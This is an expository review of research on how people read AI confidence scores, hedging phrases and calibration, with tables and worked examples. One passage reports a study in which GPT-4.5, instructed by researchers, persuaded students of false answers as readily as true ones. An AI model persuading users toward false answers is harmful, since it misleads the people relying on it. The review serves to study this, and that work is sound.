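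### Confidence against the track record

A user may also know how often the model has been right. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022, *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*) studied how people combine this knowledge with confidence scores. They asked 1,224 people to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. For each of 40 cases, people made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and confidence, and made a final prediction. They then estimated the probability that the model was right (their perceived reliability). A sentence beside each score explained that it was the model's estimate of the chance that this prediction was correct.

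The experiment varied three things between groups. Some groups saw only confidence scores between 0.5 and 0.8, and others saw only scores between 0.8 and 1. The model's stated accuracy on earlier data was 60% for some groups and 90% for others. After 20 cases, people learned that the model had been right on either 55% or 95% of them. On the last 20 cases, every group saw the same predictions, 80% of which were correct.

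The table shows the effects that Rechkemmer and Yin found on those last 20 cases, as differences between group averages in standard deviations.

| Measure | High or low confidence | Stated accuracy of 90% or 60% | Observed accuracy of 95% or 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived reliability | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreeing with the model | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switching to its answer after disagreeing | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
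| Self-reported trust | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.77 |

Higher confidence scores made people think the model's predictions were more likely to be right, but had no reliable effect on whether people followed the predictions or how much they said they trusted the model. The model's accuracy had a larger effect on both, especially the accuracy people had observed. In the first 20 cases, before people knew the observed accuracy, there was weak evidence that higher confidence also made them follow the model more often.

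Later papers describe these results differently because "trust" can refer to any of the four measures. Nizri and colleagues say that confidence had minimal impact on trust, which is true of self-reported trust. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, give a more complete description, which is also accurate. They say that confidence influenced people's beliefs about whether the model was right, while observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its answers.

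Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people regard accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. They also suspect that the effect on belief is partly anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number just seen, because people saw a score between 0 and 1 and then gave their own belief on the same scale. People may also switch only when their belief passes some threshold, so a modest change in belief often would not change what they do. In the groups whose model was right on 55% of the first 20 cases, high confidence raised average belief by only about seven percentage points.

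Ignoring the scores may have been reasonable, because for three of the four models that supplied the predictions, there was no statistically significant link between confidence and being right on the 40 cases. The comparison was also between people who saw only high scores and people who saw only low ones, so it doesn't show whether someone would follow a model more on its 95% answers than on its 60% answers, which is the main purpose of a confidence score. In the census experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people did follow the model more when its confidence was higher.

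Other studies have found that confidence does affect trust. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) tested an aid for breast-cancer care and found that low AI confidence reduced trust and agreement and slowed diagnosis. High confidence increased trust slightly, but performance also fell slightly. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies could help people understand a system's stated accuracy without necessarily improving how they relied on it.

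### The score can change people's confidence in themselves

Whether people follow a model also depends on how likely they think they are to be right without it, and the AI's confidence may change that estimate too. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to make 120 predictions about whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. People made the first 40 alone, the next 40 with the AI and the last 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was also about 80%.

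While people worked with the AI, their average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's. They rated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer to each question, so the change carried over from earlier questions. Their confidence was still closer to the AI's in the last 40 questions than in the first 40. When people learned after each question whether they had been right, the effect was weaker, and the difference between the first and last 40 questions was not statistically significant.

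People's accuracy stayed around 64%. Most people were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's confidence level made their self-confidence less accurate. Before working with the AI, more confident people tended to be slightly more accurate (r = 0.17). Afterwards, there was no detectable relationship (r = 0.03).

A well-calibrated AI could therefore make people rely on it less appropriately. Suppose someone is right 64% of the time but feels 72% sure, and the AI gives its answer 80% confidence. If they choose the answer with the higher number, they rightly follow the AI. But if their self-confidence then rises to 81%, they keep their own answer, although they are no better at the task.

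Among the people the AI advised, those with poorly calibrated self-confidence tended to make worse final decisions (r = −0.22). But people who are bad at the task tend to have both problems, so this correlation doesn't show that the change in confidence caused the errors.

It is also unclear how much of the change came from the AI's confidence. Most people started out less confident than the AI, so anything that made them surer, including practice, would have brought them closer to it. Li and colleagues point out that some people who started out more confident than the AI became less so, but this could also happen by chance when someone's first ratings are unusually high. A comparison group with a less confident AI would have made the test better. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives some support for an immediate effect. People were about a quarter of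 a point more confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI's certainty was high.

### Percentages or labels?

Designers can replace the percentage with a label such as "high", "medium" or "low". Most people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, although some found them vague without an explanation of where they came from. People often thought a label was enough for simple questions. Labels don't solve the reference-class problem, because some readers may also take "high confidence" to mean "already checked".

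Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or the dose of a drug. Some screenshots showed confidence as 85% or 30%, while others used "high" or "low" labels, another format or no indicator. Across the formats that showed confidence, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 on average and that of low-confidence answers 3.62. This difference is only about a sixth of a standard deviation, and it didn't vary detectably between formats. People trusted the chatbot slightly more (by 0.13 standard deviations) when it showed labels than when it showed percentages.

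The small effect is surprising, since an answer with a 30% chance of being right is probably wrong. But each person saw only one answer and had no other score to compare it with. In the logic-puzzle study by Fregosi and colleagues, people saw labels change between high, medium and low from one puzzle to the next, and the labels clearly influenced them. People may respond more to a score when they can see it vary, and they may also read it differently with practice.

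Labels also hide information that some users need. Suppose a calibrated system marks every answer above 80% as "high", and half of those answers have 82% confidence and half have 95%. If a right answer gains the user one unit and a wrong one loses six, relying on an 82% answer loses an average of 0.26 units, while relying on a 95% answer gains 0.65. A user who sees only "high" can't tell the two groups apart, and gains an average of 0.195 units per answer by relying on all of them. With percentages, the user could rely on the 95% answers alone and gain 0.325 units per "high" answer. By choosing 80% as the cut-off, the designer has in effect assumed how much the user stands to gain or lose.

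Some users interpret percentages using their own cut-offs. In comments collected for *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), one person became very sceptical below 50%, while another investigated answers below 45% but later felt comfortable with anything above 40%. Such cut-offs may not suit the decision. Someone who can only guess between four options has a 25% chance of being right, so they would do better to follow an answer with a 40% chance.

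*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), a collection of design guidelines, recommends translating confidence into familiar concepts and showing numbers where people expect statistics. It also advises designers to turn confidence into a suggestion about what to do where possible. Users then don't have to interpret a percentage, but the designer has to know what each user stands to gain or lose.

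## How do people judge a model's confidence from its words?

Most people who use a chatbot see no confidence score. They judge how likely an answer is to be right from cues in the text, such as its length, its level of detail and phrases like "I'm sure". A model's internal probabilities can therefore be well calibrated while its users can't tell which answers to doubt.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

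Steyvers and colleagues measured how much information is lost between the model and the reader. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers took each model's confidence from its token probabilities, which the 301 participants never saw. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

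Of these participants, 122 read explanations that the models had written without any special instructions about confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Model's AUC | People's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between the last two columns the discrimination gap. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, while people did only slightly better than chance. The calibration gap is the difference between people's expected calibration error (ECE) and the model's. People's ECE was much higher in all three cases, and was about 0.29 for GPT-3.5. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mostly because people overestimated how often the models were right. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were no better at judging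 the answers.

The choice of questions may have exaggerated the overestimate. The researchers picked questions that spread the models' confidence roughly evenly, which brought in more hard questions than a random draw would have. Participants couldn't have known this, and some may have had a fair idea of how good the models usually were. The choice of questions explains the discrimination gap less easily, because people and models judged the same answers.

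### Longer answers seem more reliable

Another 179 people read explanations that the researchers had varied in stated confidence and length. The model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and it gave a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

The phrases strongly affected people's judgments in the expected direction. People also gave higher probabilities to answers with long explanations than to those with short ones, and the lowest to answers with no explanation. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the phrase alone.

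Both figures are lower than the 0.59 to 0.60 for ordinary explanations, probably because the researchers assigned the phrases without regard to the model's confidence. The phrases also changed the content of the explanations. Telling a model to sound unsure can make it give bad reasons for doubt. For example, when asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

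### Matching the phrase to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the phrase depended on the model's confidence. Their rule uses "not sure" below one cut-off, "sure" above a higher one, and "somewhat sure" in between. To test it, they reused the judgments they had already collected, keeping only those where the phrase happened to match the rule.

Both gaps narrowed for all three models, although people's calibration error generally stayed above the model's. The simulation may understate how much the rule could narrow the gaps, since nobody used a chatbot whose phrases were consistently informative. People who did might learn to pay more attention to the phrases.

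In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer themselves. Matching the phrases to the model's confidence improved their beliefs but did not make their answers more accurate. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

The participants knew so little about the subjects that even an answer they doubted was usually better than their own, so they couldn't make use of their doubts. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can look up the correct one, ask an expert or leave the question blank.

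### When does hedging make reliance more selective?

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer introduced by different phrases.

| Phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase. Small differences therefore mean little, but the large ones are clear enough. "I'm not sure, maybe it's" made almost everyone reject the answer, and "I'm not sure" was the expression of doubt that chat models produced most often. If a model uses this phrase for answers that are right 45% of the time, readers with no better source will reject many correct answers.

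Suppose readers accept a share s of plainly stated answers and a smaller share t of hedged ones, and have only the wording to go on. The share of right answers they accept is s − (s − t) × P(hedge | right), and the same formula with "wrong" gives the share of wrong answers they accept. Subtracting the second from the first gives

right answers accepted − wrong answers accepted = (s − t) × [P(hedge | wrong) − P(hedge | right)]

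Hedging makes readers' reliance selective only if they react to hedges and the model hedges more often when it is wrong. Suppose readers accept 84% of unhedged answers and 4% of hedged ones. If the model hedges on 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, readers accept 36% of the wrong answers and 68% of the right ones. If it instead hedges on 40% of both, readers accept 52% of both, so hedging reduces their reliance without making it more selective.

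In an experiment reported in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half of them. For some participants, the system hedged on a random half of its answers, so the hedges didn't indicate which answers were right. First-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it. These people also gave more right answers than those who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...") had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant, although this doesn't establish that the two wordings differ.

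Random hedges may have improved accuracy by prompting people to check answers, even though the hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong. Participants could use any source they liked, including links in the system's answers. Someone who checks a hedged answer will tend to keep it if it is right and drop it if it is wrong. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues traced the improvement to people accepting fewer wrong answers, which fits this explanation.

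The benefit also depends on how accurate the system is. Suppose random hedges lead someone to replace 20 of a system's answers with their own research, which is right 70% of the time. They gain four right answers if the system is right half the time, but lose four if it is right 90% of the time.

### How much of this applies to newer models?

The models in both gap measurements and the phrase-matching simulation are now several generations old, so the figures are best treated as historical. Newer models are more accurate, which could shrink the calibration gap even if people judge answers as they did before. A user who expects 85% of answers to be right is off by 30 percentage points for a model with 55% accuracy, but by only 5 for one with 90%. The smaller gap wouldn't help the user tell which answers are wrong.

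*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared a baseline with three displays that showed a language model's uncertainty at different levels of detail. Participants' average confidence in the model's answers was between 3.4 and 3.6 out of 5 in all four versions, with no significant difference. They had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since they were more confident when the model was right. Because they rated their confidence on a five-point scale, the results don't give a new figure for the calibration gap.

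There is more evidence about the models, and it suggests that a model's stated confidence may not reflect its internal signals, so information can be lost before a reader sees any text. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report documented how training on human feedback affected calibration, but that later releases didn't continue this reporting. Outside researchers have had to measure calibration themselves, often by asking models how confident they are.

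### Internal signals that don't reach the stated confidence

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* compared stated confidence with token probabilities in four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered questions and rated its confidence. In a separate step, the model saw its answer again and chose between giving that answer to a user and saying "I don't know".

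Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for confidence stated as a number. Stated confidence predicted whether the model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by a median of 0.20 in AUC. For token probabilities, the difference was only about 0.02.

The study tested whether stated confidence is just a noisy estimate of correctness, with the model withholding an answer whenever that estimate is low. It removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would answer, but was almost useless for predicting whether the answer was correct. The same pattern appeared in four reasoning models, including a preview of Gemini 3 Flash.

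The loss can be larger in small models. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) found that Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions. Its stated confidence had an AUC of 0.554, while a simple classifier trained on its internal activations reached 0.805.

Cacioli then tried to train the model to state its confidence better, using how often it got each question right in ten attempts. The planned version failed because it left out questions the model usually got wrong, so the training data contained almost no examples of low confidence. Putting those questions back raised the AUC to 0.774, but the model gave almost every answer either 5% or 95% confidence. Answers given 95% confidence were right 77% of the time, and those given 5% were right 22% of the time. Relabelling the two scores as 77% and 22% would fix this mismatch. A bigger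 drawback is that the model's accuracy on trivia fell from 57% to 50%.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the internal components that inflate confidence in two models with about three billion parameters. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly with high confidence, replaced its answer with the correct one, and traced which components changed its confidence rating. A small set in the middle and later layers accounted for most of the inflation.

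Adjusting the ten most important components cut one model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.492 to 0.111 on a set of factual questions. For the other model, one adjustment cut ECE from 0.570 to 0.018. Another cut it only to 0.063 but gave a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161), so the version with the lowest ECE was probably worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Why do models sound so sure?

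Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons. Developers train chatbots on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. And once a model has given an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) gives some support to both ideas. It found that models trained to follow instructions were significantly worse calibrated than their base models in every chat format tested, and concluded that this later training was the main cause. To test whether models favour their own answers, the researchers presented an answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, then asked how likely it was to be correct. They concluded that models are overconfident in their own responses.

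*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six of the strongest models on a narrow task, identifying an author's age from their writing. In five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher for wrong answers. Average confidence also differed a lot between models, so a high number mostly reflected which model the user had asked.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It tested 15 models on 200 questions, and two had better Brier scores than the human tester. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence clearly separated its right answers from its wrong ones. But several models did worse than a baseline that guessed at random with suitably low confidence, the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better than older ones. Together, the two studies suggest that a user can't assume a model's stated confidence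 is informative just because the model is recent or its confidence was informative on another task.

### Do models and people mean the same thing by "very likely"?

A model that expresses its confidence in words also needs to use those words as its readers do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, up to GPT-5.5, to put a number on 11 expressions, and compared the results with averages from 20 earlier studies of people.

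The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave nearly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave somewhat higher numbers for most of the others. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. It is a poor word for either to use, because some people place it near zero and others near 50%.

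A model can define a phrase correctly and still misuse it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, studied how models use confidence phrases in their answers. Their method scores each phrase, adjusting the scores to predict as accurately as possible which answers are right. The table shows some results for GPT-4o on science questions.

| Phrase | Score fitted to GPT-4o's answers | Average meaning for people |
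|---|---|---|
| "absolutely certain" | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| "confident" | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| "almost certain" | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| "very likely" | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| "likely" | 0.00 | 0.66 |

If the scores in the table are probabilities, GPT-4o's "likely" answers were never right, which is hard to believe. The scores may instead have been rescaled, since the lowest is exactly 0 and the highest exactly 1. Some phrases may also have been too rare to score reliably. The order of the phrases is more informative than their scores, and it suggests that GPT-4o's "very likely" signalled much more doubt than a reader would infer.

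The mismatch also depends on the task. When Duan and colleagues scored GPT-4o's confidence phrases on school maths problems by the average meaning people give them, the AUC was 0.41, which means wrong answers tended to come with more confident-sounding phrases than right ones. Scores fitted to the model raised the AUC to about 0.6. A program can use these fitted scores, but a reader who sees "very likely" in a chat window can rely only on its ordinary meaning.

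### Do models act on their stated confidence?

Readers may also assume that a chatbot is confident simply because it answered. That would be reasonable if models declined to answer whenever the risk of a mistake was too high. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether they do. Models gained one point for a right answer, lost λ points for a wrong one and scored zero for declining. As in the earlier examples, the best policy is to answer only when confidence is above a threshold. Here the threshold is λ / (1 + λ), or about 99% when λ is 100.

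The models almost never declined to answer, even at the highest penalties for wrong answers. On a very difficult expert exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 mini's average stated confidence was 67%, but its choices matched the best policy for that confidence only 26% of the time. When a simple program applied that policy to the model's stated confidence, the average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, improved from −0.54 to −0.09. The score stayed negative because the stated confidence was too high. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

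This is compatible with the finding that stated confidence predicts whether a model will stand by its answer, since a model might decline mainly when its confidence is low without becoming more cautious as the penalty rises. The set-ups also differed. The models that reviewed an answer they had already given withheld between 6% and 83% of their answers, depending on the model and the questions, while Wang and colleagues had models decide whether to answer in response to a stated penalty. Either way, a model's decision to answer is weak evidence that it is sure enough for a decision where mistakes have serious consequences.

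### Training models for the reader

Band, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to calibrate readers' beliefs directly. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, they call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated predictions about related questions. For example, a doctor might read a model's case notes and then estimate the chance of each diagnosis. The definition depends on the reader, so the same text can be calibrated for one person and miscalibrated for another. Unlike ordinary model calibration, it takes into account how readers interpret the model's words.

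Llama 2 7B was trained in two steps. First, it wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, another model summarized them with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared, and Llama learned to write paragraphs like these summaries. In the second step, a program standing in for the reader used each new paragraph to answer a related question, and Llama received a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability the program assigned to the correct answer.

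Because the reward is logarithmic, overstating confidence lowers the average reward. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model's answer is right 60% of the time. If its text leads the reader to believe 60%, the average reward is −0.67. If it leads the reader to believe 90%, the average is −0.98, because the large penalty when the answer is wrong outweighs the small gain when it is right.

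When Band and colleagues tested their model on people, readers' predictions were at least as accurate as with a version of Llama trained only to be factual, and better calibrated. Readers' confidence also varied widely, so the model hadn't simply learned to suggest its average accuracy every time. But the researchers had told readers to ignore what they already knew, so the results don't show how the method works for people with knowledge of their own.

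*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) also trained models using a simulated listener. A "speaker" model wrote several answers to each trivia question, and a "listener" model accepted or rejected each one. The listener saw the text with the answer itself removed, so its decision depended mainly on how confident the text sounded. Training favoured right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected, and treated an accepted wrong answer as the worst outcome. Training the speaker only to be convincing would not have encouraged it to hedge.

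Five people then judged answers from Mistral-7B before and after this training. The results leave out questions to which they already knew the answer.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong or missing answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |

The gap between the two acceptance rates grew from 8 percentage points to 40, so people became more selective rather than just accepting fewer answers. This may be partly because the trained model said "I don't know" more often. In a separate automated test, it gave no answer to 25% of questions, up from less than 1% before training. It also learned to sound more certain when it was right. For example, it supported a correct answer about the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor with "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The result is promising, but it comes from five people and one small model.

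Several later methods train the number a model states and don't measure what readers believe. Cacioli mentions one, ConfTuner (2025), which uses a penalty similar to the Brier score. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the wording. Its system estimates how confident an answer sounds, corrects that estimate using the model's record, finds hedging phrases that match the corrected value, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. It also accounts for how much readers disagree about a phrase, so it can distinguish phrases with the same average meaning.

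The system improved calibration by up to 58% in tests on five openly available models, but language models rather than people judged how confident the rewritten answers sounded. The comparison by Petridis and colleagues suggests that if a system uses "possible" for answers that are right 51% of the time, a typical language model will interpret the word correctly, but the average person will take it to mean a 37% chance of being right.

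## Can people rely appropriately on a model whose scores are miscalibrated?

Suppose a model's 90% answers are right 70% of the time and its 70% answers are right 40% of the time. Someone who knows this can read 90% as 70% and 70% as 40%, and rely on the model as they would if it had displayed the correct numbers. So calibration isn't necessary for appropriate reliance, but in practice it's difficult to find out how often the answers at each score are right.

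### What users can and can't undo

As before, a(c) is the share of answers displayed with confidence c that are correct. A user who knows a(c) for every score can replace each score c with a(c), and the resulting scores are calibrated by definition. This works for any distortion, even one where the lowest scores go with the most reliable answers.

Learning a model's record doesn't let a user separate answers that miscalibration has given the same score. Of the models compared earlier, C was overconfident but scored its more reliable answers differently from its less reliable ones, so a user who learned its record could work out how often each group was right. A was calibrated but displayed 70% for every answer, so a user couldn't tell from the scores which answers were more reliable. An informed user is therefore better off with miscalibrated scores that distinguish levels of reliability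 than with calibrated scores that don't.

Calibration still saves users a lot of work. To use a calibrated score, they need to know only that they can take it at face value. To use a miscalibrated one, they need to know a(c) at every level, for every model they use, and they have to learn it again when an update changes the scores. (An uninformed user's error can also happen to cancel the model's, as in the earlier example of someone who discounts an inflated score, but nobody can plan on that.)

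### Checking the answer instead

Some users don't need a score, because they can check the answer. A programmer can run the code a model wrote, and a lawyer can look up the case it cited.

Suppose again that relying on a right answer gains one unit and relying on a wrong one loses six. If a model's answers are right 70% of the time, relying on them unchecked loses an average of 1.1 units each. But if each check subtracts 0.2 units and always shows whether the answer is right, a user who checks every answer and uses only the right ones gains an average of 0.5 units. A score becomes useful when checks subtract more. If each one subtracts 0.4 units, the user does better to accept answers that are right 95% of the time without checking them.

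To check a model's answer, people have to rely on something other than how persuasive the model is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students discussed science and logic questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. On the questions students were least sure of, it persuaded them 82% of the time when its answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their accuracy was 51% before these conversations and 47% after.

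People resisted false answers somewhat better when they began with a firm opinion. In a later experiment with GPT-5, the last question was one that people had felt sure about. The model persuaded them 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, although the evidence for this difference was weak. Chatbots aren't normally instructed to mislead, so these figures describe an unusually bad case. Still, they suggest that discussing an answer with the model that gave it is a poor way to check it.

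### Fifty rounds with a distorted score

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn what a distorted score means. In each of 50 rounds, 200 people watched a one-second animation of coloured dots. They then saw which colour an AI had picked as the most common and how confident it was, to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgment was correct. The animation actually had equal numbers of each colour, so the score was the only useful clue.

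The AI was right in half the rounds for everyone, but its scores came in four versions. In the standard version, right answers tended to have scores above 50% and wrong ones below. The overconfident version raised all the scores, and the underconfident version lowered them all. The reversed version gave low scores to right answers and high scores to wrong ones.

The first two columns of numbers below show how accurately people judged whether the AI was right. The last column shows the accuracy of someone who took the scores literally and judged the AI right whenever its score was above 50%. That accuracy follows from the settings Li and Steyvers published.

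| Version | First 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds | Literal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% | 98% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% | 75% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% | 75% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% | 2% |

People given the overconfident or underconfident scores ended up doing much better than they would have by taking the scores literally, and about as well as people given the standard scores. They had learned to correct for the distortion, which is good evidence that people can do so in practice as well as in theory.

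The reversed score was just as informative, but people found it much harder to use. In this group, 44% were still at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 rounds, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. These people had mostly stopped responding to the score. They had learned not to take a high score as a sign that the model was right, but hadn't learned that it meant the model was probably wrong.

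### How the learning works

Li and Steyvers explain the results with a model in which people convert the displayed confidence c into a perceived reliability v:

logit v = b + w × logit c

Here b is the person's baseline trust, and w is how strongly they respond to the score. Someone who takes every score at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. After each round, the person compares their belief with the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both numbers in proportion to the error:

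- b increases by α × (g − v)
- w increases by β × (g − v) × logit c

The learning rates α and β can differ between people, and also between rounds where the AI is right and rounds where it is wrong.

Individuals varied a lot, but on average people started with b at 0.60 and w at 0.69, which means they read 50% as about 65% and 90% as about 89%. The usual prospect-theory formula would have them read 90% as 79%.

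Suppose someone with these starting values sees the overconfident AI give an answer with 80% confidence. They believe the answer is 83% likely to be right, but it turns out to be wrong. With the average learning rates for that group, b falls from 0.60 to 0.22 and w falls slightly, so the next time they see 80%, they read it as 75%. By the fiftieth round, the group's average b was −1.9 and its average w was about 2.8, so someone with those values would read 60% as 32% and 80% as 88%.

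In the reversed group, w, which describes how people read the AI's score, had to become negative. People who managed this adjusted w about 30 times faster than the others when the AI was wrong. Baseline trust changed at similar rates in both sets of people, so the slower ones also learned from their mistakes, but they adjusted how much they trusted the AI overall instead of how they read its score.

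One limitation is that participants judged answers right or wrong but never stated a probability. The model infers v from these judgments by assuming that someone who believes an answer is 70% likely to be right will call it right 70% of the time. If people instead called an answer right whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, their beliefs were less extreme than the model implies. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about people's decisions than about how likely they thought the answers were to be right.

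### The "standard" score isn't calibrated either

The standard version sounds like a calibrated baseline, but it wasn't one. On the log-odds scale, its scores followed a bell curve centred on 1 for right answers and another centred on −1 for wrong ones, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. Write x for logit c. Since the AI was right half the time, the log-odds that an answer with score c is right are the log of the ratio of the two curves' heights at x:

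[(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²] / (2 × 0.5²) = 8x

If the score were calibrated, the log-odds that the AI is right would be x instead of 8x. At a displayed 60%, x is 0.41, so the actual log-odds are 3.2 and the AI is right about 96% of the time. The same calculation for the other versions, adjusted because scores are rounded to the nearest 10%, gives the following shares of right answers.

| Version | Displayed 20% | Displayed 40% | Displayed 60% | Displayed 80% | ECE |
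|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 4% | 96% | 100% | 0.25 |
| Overconfident | 0% | 0% | 1% | 95% | 0.29 |
| Underconfident | 5% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 0.29 |
| Reversed | 100% | 96% | 4% | 0% | 0.69 |

The standard score's average is 50%, the same as the AI's accuracy, but its ECE is nearly as large as that of the overconfident and underconfident scores. People therefore reached 86 to 88% accuracy with three badly miscalibrated scores, which makes the experiment better evidence that calibration is unnecessary. But the experiment didn't include a calibrated score, so it can't show whether one would have been easier to use.

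All four versions also had almost perfect discrimination, with an AUC above 0.99. That is far better than the scores of real language models achieve, and it made the pattern easy to spot.

### When nobody marks the answers

People did much worse in two earlier experiments with 126 participants each. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. After answering, each person saw an AI's answer and confidence and could switch. People alone are right about 65% of the time on these photographs, and the AI was right 70% of the time. Its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third.

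In the first experiment, people did ten practice questions and 30 test questions without learning the right answers. After the practice, the researchers asked them whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one chose correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. Most thought their AI was well calibrated.

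In the second experiment, the researchers told people at the start which kind of AI they had. They also marked each practice answer and reported the AI's overall accuracy afterwards. This time 76% and 74% chose correctly, though they may just have remembered what the researchers had told them. The 30 test questions again came without feedback.

| AI's average confidence | Told about calibration? | How often people switched to the AI's answer | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points |
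|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 40% | 6.5 |
| 70% | No | 57% | 11.9 |
| 80% | No | 70% | 7.2 |
| 60% | Yes | 45% | 7.0 |
| 70% | Yes | 59% | 12.5 |
| 80% | Yes | 46% | 8.0 |

Without the warning, people followed the AI more when its confidence scores were higher, although it was equally accurate in all three groups. Those with the overconfident AI accepted more of its wrong answers, and those with the underconfident AI rejected more of its right ones. Both groups gained less from the advice than people whose AI had an average confidence that matched its accuracy.

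The warning stopped people from over-relying on the overconfident AI, but they then relied on it too little, switching to its answers less often than people shown the 70% scores did. They lost trust in its predictions as well as its scores, although the predictions were just as accurate as before. Li et al. suggest that people judge an AI as they would a colleague, seeing overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill.

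The wording of the warning may have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, while the real gap was 10. Someone who subtracted 20 points from a typical score of 80% would estimate the AI's accuracy at 60%, slightly below their own, and would have little reason to switch. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the warning about underconfidence also used a gap of 20 points, which should have made people follow that AI much more, and it had no clear effect.

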